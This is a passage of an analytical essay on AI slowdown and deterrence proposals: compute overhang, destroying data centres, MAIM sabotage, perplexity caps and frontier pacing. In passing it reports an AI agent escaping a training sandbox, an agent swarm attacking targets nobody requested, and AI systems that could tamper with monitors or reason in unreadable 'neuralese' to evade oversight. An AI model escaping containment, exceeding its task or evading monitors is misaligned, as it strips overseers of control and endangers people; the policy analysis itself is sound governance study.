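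### Chips and methods that pile up

A pause can also shorten breakout time while it lasts. Any limit on AI may leave chips or known methods unused. This unused capacity, called an overhang, would allow a sudden jump in AI capability if the limit failed. AI 2040 would create a very large overhang because it mostly holds back software while data centres keep growing.

Tom Davidson made this objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and much more slowly from 2034. Davidson rounds this to a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold increase by 2040.

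The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would be

5^2 = 25 times as fast in 2033, and 5^4 = 625 times as fast in 2040.

If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

Fourteen hours is probably too short. In the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, one reader objects that some steps take time however many chips a company has. If researchers have to wait a week to see whether an attempt worked, more computing power won't bring the result forward. If 5% of the original year consisted of such waiting, the explosion would take at least 18 days, even in 2040. The fivefold estimate also matters a great deal. If each tenfold increase in computing power only doubled the speed,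 the 2040 explosion would take

365 / 2^4 ≈ 23 days.

Even so, that is about a third of the time METR's evaluators spent examining a single company that was cooperating with them.

Banned methods would accumulate too. Companies would keep publishing new methods, and a joint body called the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A company or government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones at once. If those methods would have made AI 40% more efficient each year, ten years' worth would make it about 30 times more efficient, on top of the gain from the extra chips.

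More projects would also be able to attempt an intelligence explosion, because the plan deliberately helps other companies and countries catch up. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, since anyone who suspected a rival of preparing to break it would have a reason to break it first. If the deal then collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal.

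How much harm a breakdown does depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an immediate race was 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster race later adds little risk. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the deal could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent, because the build-up of chips during the pause would end the shortage.

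In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a small covert project could succeed within two years should expect the big companies to need only months. If progress depends heavily on chips, covert projects are less worrying, but the build-up is more dangerous. The better chip controls work, the more a violator gains from having 10,000 times as many chips.

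### Destroying the data centres

The plan is meant to ensure that the new chips don't survive a breakdown. It places China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. In the scenario, each owner is expected to wreck its own chips rather than let the rival capture them. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a coded message. The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

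Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because politicians may distrust a technical switch that someone might hack, whereas anyone can understand that foreign troops could reach a building. Placing the data centres in third countries should also limit escalation, because a Chinese missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. The threat applies if one side secretly attempts to build superintelligence or stops letting the other see its research, or if a war over Taiwan ends the deal for unrelated reasons.

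Davidson's first doubt is whether a violation would be detected quickly enough. Several days could be too long, because the violator might finish the intelligence explosion or copy its model and methods to a safe place before losing the data centres. The violator could also tamper with the monitoring equipment, and might have millions of expert-level AI systems to search it for weaknesses. Davidson therefore wants AI companies everywhere to train their models to refuse such work. This would be hard to do well, because the people who strengthen the equipment also have to look for its weaknesses.

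To detect violations quickly, Kokotajlo would have companies publish logs of their research as it happens. Rival companies and foreign governments could then read the logs, and rivals have good reason to raise the alarm. If auditors only visited once a month, a company could wait for them to leave, and the auditors might mistake the training of a superintelligence for harmless safety research. Published logs should catch most companies that break the rules openly. This helps less if the logs are false, and a government planning a breakout would try to falsify them.

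The second doubt is whether the rival could destroy the data centres in time. A violator could secretly disable the switches in its chips and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. Enforcement would be harder with more than two leading powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably go within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither could disable all of Europe's data centres alone, so the United States would have to trust China to do its part. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

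### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the data centres but would choose not to. The scheme's name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because it expects the other to retaliate. The safe outcome there is that nobody attacks, whereas the AI deal works only if each side believes the other's threat to attack.

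If the United States broke the deal, China would have a reason not to destroy the American data centres, because it could expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would therefore protect the country that broke the deal.

The losses would go well beyond data centres. A violator that still had its chip factories could build new data centres, and robots could rebuild the factories if those were destroyed too. The plan therefore also puts AI-driven industry where rivals can destroy it. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean losing most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against a decision like this.

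China would have a further reason to hold back. In the scenario, the United States has about 35% of the world's AI computing power in 2040 and China about 20%. Both countries also keep chips in storage that the threat doesn't cover, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. If both sides destroyed the chips that the threat does cover, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. If neither side destroyed anything, China would enter the race in a much stronger position than it has today, with access to all the published methods. Davidson considers that outcome dangerous as well, because he thinks it could end in a global dictatorship.

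A government in China's position could reason as follows. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if it does nothing, q the chance if it attacks, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the economic cost of attacking. It should attack only if

(p − q) × L > C.

If C is a fifth of L, attacking is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points. An attack may not lower the risk that much if the violator has already copied its model to a hidden site. C also grows as the economy comes to depend on AI, so governments might accept a risk in 2040 that they would have refused in 2032.

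In the same interview, Kokotajlo agrees that destroying data centres would cause huge losses, and says it should, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which might also break existing alignment methods. The United States might object and impose tariffs, but it probably wouldn't destroy everyone's data centres. He expects governments to do that only when they fear something even worse, such as a rival about to take complete control.

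Kokotajlo also describes how the threat could fail. After several good years, a new American president who favours AI allows companies to start an intelligence explosion, because real progress on alignment seems to have made it safe. Other governments have doubts but don't carry out their threat, because they don't want to wreck their economies over a danger they think is unlikely. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present course, since people would have had years to study the systems and criticise the evidence for their safety.

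That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but a weaker defence of the threat. If governments judge the risk correctly, they will attack only when it is high. But Kokotajlo's greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous because they wrongly believe it is safe, and in that case nobody would carry out the threat.

Davidson suggests taking the decision away from politicians. Highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat credible and fast, but it would also make false alarms extremely costly. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

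1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

Governments would also have to trust AI with a decision of this size before researchers had finished working out how to make AI trustworthy.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Countries could also deter a breakout without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to superintelligence. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz describes AI 2040's threat to data centres as a version of MAIM.

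Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to defeat every rival, even nuclear powers, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals could not rely on that country's promises, but they could damage its AI projects. These projects are often poorly secured, and they depend on a fragile supply of chips and on large, hot data centres that are hard to hide underground. If every government knows this, none can expect to win by racing.

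The attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. This helps with Davidson's problem of willingness, because the first steps carry little risk for the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM shouldn't be compared to nuclear retaliation, because it means stopping a project before it succeeds, as with efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and the attacker doesn't have to be identifiable. But if cyberattacks fail and only missiles are left, the attacker again has to weigh superintelligence against a possible war.

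Critics have argued most about the red line, the activity that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to act and that a country could approach it gradually, with no single step justifying an attack. Foreign governments would also struggle to see how close a company was to the line. Supporters of MAIM say the threat of sabotage could force rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, because governments would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

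Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. This is a good answer when a project advances slowly enough for both sides to exchange warnings.

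Whether sabotage would work therefore depends heavily on the speed of an intelligence explosion. David Abecassis, one of the critics, thinks autonomous research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage. They may be right about the near future. But if governments had first allowed a 100-fold build-up of chips, a one-year explosion could shrink to about two weeks, and their reply would no longer hold. Sabotage is a more plausible safeguard now than it would be late in the AI 2040 plan.

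Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI notes that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the critique's war games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both continued to develop AI, at a slower pace. Hendrycks and Khoja consider delay useful in itself, particularly if the threat of sabotage pushes a country towards less risky methods. A government that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. But if sabotage can only delay projects, it can't keep AI at human level by itself.

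Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research organisation raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja summarise. A country would lose its AI project whether it gave in to the threat or carried on and was attacked, so it may decide to risk carrying on. Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country seeking complete dominance is the one using coercion, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence.

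Better security could make the stand-off more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become very unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. But weak security also helps criminals and spies steal models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that governments can improve both abilities.

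Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely such deterrence is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. In that case, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give

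0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Delaney estimates that the delay from MAIM could be as short as six months, while AI 2040 calls for about ten years. Delaney says a longer stand-off would depend on reliable verification, because otherwise each side would be tempted to break out secretly before the other did. MAIM might help get governments to negotiate, but by Delaney's figures it probably couldn't replace the agreement.

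### Freezing chips instead of methods

Since the build-up of chips causes much of the danger, Davidson would start by stopping it. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, companies would have to build the missing data centres before they could use them. Even if computing power then grew fivefold a year, the fastest rate in the AI 2040 scenario, it would rise by only

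5^(14/365) − 1 ≈ 6%

in the first two weeks. Governments would have much more time to react than if the chips already existed.

The main downside may be less trustworthy AI. A company with plenty of chips can run large models with the readable reasoning that the plan's monitors rely on. If chips are scarce, companies have a stronger incentive to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read directly. Kokotajlo also expects new designs to be more dangerous than bigger versions of familiar ones, because they are more likely to break existing safety methods.

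Extra chips could also make up for inefficient safety measures. Suppose a safe design needs ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one. If the available computing power grew fivefold each year, it would cover the difference in about 17 months. If the number of chips were frozen, companies would have to accept much less useful AI or find a more efficient design.

Davidson agrees that these are serious drawbacks, but points out that people will eventually have to learn to align systems that reason in neuralese. They could learn gradually, with help from weaker systems they already trust. Leaving neuralese until after a huge build-up would add it to the powerful methods that a violator could suddenly adopt.

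Covert projects would also be harder to stop under a hardware freeze, because methods can leak to them in a way that data centres can't. The 1.5% of chips that might stay hidden would shrink to less than one part in 600,000 of the total if the world's supply grew 10,000-fold, but would remain 1.5% under a freeze. To counter this, Davidson suggests stronger security, methods that work only at very large scale, and software designed to run well only on the legal projects' chips. All three would conflict to some degree with AI 2040's policy of publishing research.

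Davidson's strongest argument is that governments can change their minds more easily if they freeze chips first. If software proved too dangerous, they could allow more data centres, though construction would take time. If they built the data centres first and then found that they couldn't reliably monitor or destroy them, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world.

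Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. But he sees reversibility differently, because building chips is politically hard to undo, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Freezing chips looks like the better first step if a known method is useless without a great deal of computing power. Slowing research would matter more if a future method could run on modest hardware.

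The economic effects of a freeze could change how long the deal lasts. Kokotajlo expects much less growth without new data centres, unless companies move to more capable AI to make up for the shortage. Voters and governments would therefore lose less by leaving the deal. But a smaller AI economy would also make a threat to destroy data centres less costly to carry out.

The AI Futures Project doesn't favour building more data centres under all circumstances. According to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, an unofficial summary, Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, recommends building them only if three conditions hold. Fast growth has to bring large benefits, for instance because covert projects are a serious threat. Verification also has to be reliable, and so does the plan to destroy the data centres. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would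 hold only

0.8^3 ≈ 51%

of the time. Governments can test monitoring equipment in advance, but they can't fully test whether a future president would sacrifice much of the economy to carry out a threat. It therefore seems safer to keep chip production limited at first, and to allow more data centres only in quantities that governments would plausibly be willing to destroy.

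## OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise over time

A fixed limit becomes more dangerous to break as unused chips and methods accumulate. A limit that rose periodically would let companies use some of them, so a breach should cause a smaller jump in capability. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026.

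### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's proposal, set out by Altman and Brockman, would let AI exceed human level but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that they want every leading AI company to promise the same. They also want shared rules, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it), and that the pause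 hurt its competitive position.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where it should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

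In 2023, Altman and Brockman were more pessimistic about stopping superintelligence. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which they wrote with their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, they argued that preventing it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the possible benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more groups were trying. They thought stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

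All of those obstacles remain. The new statement mostly describes what OpenAI would be willing to give up, and it doesn't explain how anyone could stop a less willing developer.

The 2023 paper was more specific about enforcement. It called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect and audit every project above some level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers used the results. The paper also suggested that companies might agree on a maximum yearly rate of growth in AI capability, an early version of the present idea.

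### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A token that the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one that it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and

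perplexity = e^(average loss).

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is typically as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Jakub Pachocki's essay. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these are perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That window is 0.06 to 0.08 below the mathematics model, about as far as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5.

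Pachocki trusts the measure because predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a token probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log2 p bits, so a model that predicts better can compress the same text into a smaller file. On the figures above, the mathematics model would need about 1.1 bits per token, compared with 1.4 for GPT-3.5.

A model can make its early gains by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Once it has learned those, it can improve mainly by getting better at whatever the text is about. To predict the last line of a calculation, for example, it helps to be able to do the calculation. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from this kind of progress. He also likes that the measure doesn't depend on how a company did its research, so it would work just as well if AI systems did most of that research.

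But the scale has no mark for a typical person or a top expert, and it doesn't show where danger begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which will appear in the next window either. A regulator could use perplexity to judge whether one model is more capable than another, but would have to guess the score at which models become too dangerous.

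### How a cap on perplexity would work

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expects the current ones to become less effective as models improve.

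Suppose companies set the first limit at a loss of 0.70. They would need text that no model had trained on, and each company would test its model on this text during pretraining. Loss usually falls along a fairly smooth curve, so a company could predict when its model would reach the limit and stop before then. Once researchers had built the new monitor, the companies would agree on a lower limit and pretraining could continue.

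A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a fixed cap on training compute, which permits better models every year as methods improve. A more efficient pretraining method lowers the model's loss, so a company couldn't use it to get past the limit. One METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, and another, Ajeya Cotra, calls it a natural metric to build limits around.

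Comparing companies is harder, since they split text into tokens differently. Take a passage of 1,000 words on which two models have the same total loss of 1,000. If one model splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are

1,000 / 1,250 = 0.80 and 1,000 / 1,600 ≈ 0.63,

although they predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

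The choice of test text is harder to settle. The text must be newer than anything in the training data, so companies would have to keep replacing it, and a change in scores might then come from the new text rather than the model. OpenAI concedes that it has little such text. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI tests its models on computer code, which recent models train on more heavily than earlier ones.

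### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

First, it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with an index that combines many tests of ability into one number. The index is Anthropic's version of one from the research group Epoch AI. The table gives Kaplan's figures as Faisal (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

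| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic measured the Claude models' losses on its own tests, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Within OpenAI's models, reinforcement learning raised the score from 127 to 149 but barely changed the loss. A cap set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

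A company could also raise its loss on purpose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that changes to training could make the number worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. One crude trick would be to make the model always put 10% of its probability on nonsense tokens. Every real token would then have 0.9 times its old probability, which adds

−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

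to the loss. A model at 0.70 would appear to be at about 0.81. When the company ran the model, it could simply delete the nonsense and get the original back. An auditor would probably notice something this blatant, but might miss a gap in the training data that happened to match part of the test.

The last drawback is that a badly designed cap could make AI development more dangerous as well as slower. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

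Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's paper on measuring the pace of development already includes estimates of the share of its research that AI leads, along with figures on how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

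These additions would cover the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But with tests of ability, a company near a limit would again want its models to score badly. Requiring all the measurements together would help, since the company would then have to hide progress on several of them at once.

Kaplan's examples are all from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of the company's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply in 2026. A cap at 0.89 in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and probably little else until late 2025, but would have ruled out the strongest models of 2026. The lowest loss on Anthropic's curve also belongs to its most capable internal system. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) reports that Kaplan's article mentions an internal model that scores 186.3, against 179.4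 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public one. So a cap might slow progress more today than the older figures suggest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

### How much progress a cap would leave

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. The weights are public, so he could calculate the models' perplexity himself.

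For each one, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base model (the model after pretraining). He corrected for differences in how the models split text, and used only text newer than any of them. He then fitted a linear formula to predict a finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its own release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

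The part that depends on the date shows how much models gained without better pretraining. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so the share is

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%,

with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, on code or on other material. That also weakens Ord's worry about code, though it doesn't rule out other problems with OpenAI's curve.

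If the same held for the leading companies, a permanent cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. An advance that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years at the ends of the interval. A cap alone would delay advances but wouldn't keep AI below any particular level. Ivanov thinks halving the pace is better than doing nothing and may even be the right amount.

Ivanov treats the halving as the most a cap could achieve. With pretraining closed off, companies would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and both could improve faster than they do now. But the estimate may instead understate a cap's effect. Open-weight developers can improve their models without changing the base model by training on the output of stronger closed models. If a cap held back the closed models too, open-weight developers would gain less from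 this training.

The sample is small, and it excludes DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models, because that model didn't fit on Ivanov's machine. Results shifted more when he looked at models from only one company, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time. He isn't sure that the figure applies to closed models.

The estimate also creates a problem for OpenAI's second principle. A company might show in January that its monitors work on a model at the limit. By December it could have a much more capable model with the same loss, and a perplexity limit would not require it to test the monitors again. The demonstration would need an expiry date, or companies would have to repeat it for every new model, even if the loss had not changed.

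Another option is to limit the computing power that goes into making AI more capable, as in Dean and Larsen's slowdown. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work such a limit would cover. They want a measure that slows progress substantially when a regulator tightens it, that companies can't escape by relabelling what they do, and that experts can apply without much argument. Experts could readily agree on how to apply perplexity, but on Ivanov's figures it would achieve about half of the slowing they want, and Kaplan's objections suggest that companies could easily get around it. Westover and Sheffield's own definition would cover reinforcement learning, but somebody would have to sort each company's work into categories, and they accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count some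 harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that matters.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Pachocki presented his figures as a contribution to a debate that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined two months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. His second is the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

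Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, since the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree. Studying alignment in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and its allies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei warns that some agreements between companies raise legal difficulties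 and will need government support.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the development of the most capable models and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely.

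One of his proposals is that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because it was concerned about self-improvement.

A waiting period would do little at first and much more if AI development became very fast. As an illustration, take a wait of 30 days, and assume that each new model has to come into use before work on the next can start. If a company needs 120 days to build each model, the wait reduces the number of generations from about 3 a year to

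365 / (120 + 30) ≈ 2.4.

If it needs only a week, the wait reduces the number from 52 to

365 / (7 + 30) ≈ 10.

The rule would slow a software explosion without anyone having to decide whether one had begun. But a company could still use its previous model in the meantime, which would reduce the effect.

Anthropic's commercial position makes some people suspicious of all this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks, but asks why the industry should get to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A leading company may well benefit from rules that keep its rivals from catching up. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this, since lawmakers would set the rules, but they would depend heavily on measurements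 that AI companies invent and supply.

### What would make the limits bind

With a rising limit, lawmakers would not have to define human level, which is a major difficulty for other proposals. They would need only a number and a condition for changing it. They could also correct a mistake at the next step, whereas a treaty that permanently forbids superintelligence must correctly define where superintelligence begins.

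The proposal also gives companies a commercial reason to work on safety. A developer waiting at a limit loses money every month until it can show good enough safeguards. The strength of this incentive depends on whose safeguards count. Pachocki's milestones concern what people in general can understand and monitor, so a breakthrough by one company would let all of them proceed, and each might prefer to let the others pay for the research. If each company had to show that its own safeguards were good enough, the companies that did the research would benefit from it. But some would then move ahead while others waited, and the companies would no longer share the same limits.

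The same pressure could make the limits ineffective. Companies that want to continue have good reason to set the first limit at a level they don't expect to reach soon, and then to accept a weak demonstration when they do reach it. With the first limit at 0.68, OpenAI could still make one more advance as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 before the limit stopped it. Downes's complaint is fair as long as nobody has named a number. It would be much weaker if companies set a limit that their next models would otherwise cross, and let someone independent decide when to raise it.

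Even a strict limit depends on rivals following it too. On Ivanov's central estimate, a company that respected a cap while others ignored it would gain 6.9 points a year instead of 13.3, and would fall about six months further behind every year. Few companies could bear that for long. Altman says that AI companies have already agreed to establish common standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and he and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But companies will find such a promise harder to keep once it holds them back, and a developer in another country may never make it.

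Under a law like the one Amodei wants, the embedded evaluators could check American companies' loss and look for tricks in the training code, but the law wouldn't cover Chinese developers. Amodei would keep the American restrictions on exporting AI chips to slow Chinese developers down while seeking an agreement on safety. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't let foreign inspectors measure the loss of an unreleased model. Each government would need that access before it could trust the other to stop at the same loss.
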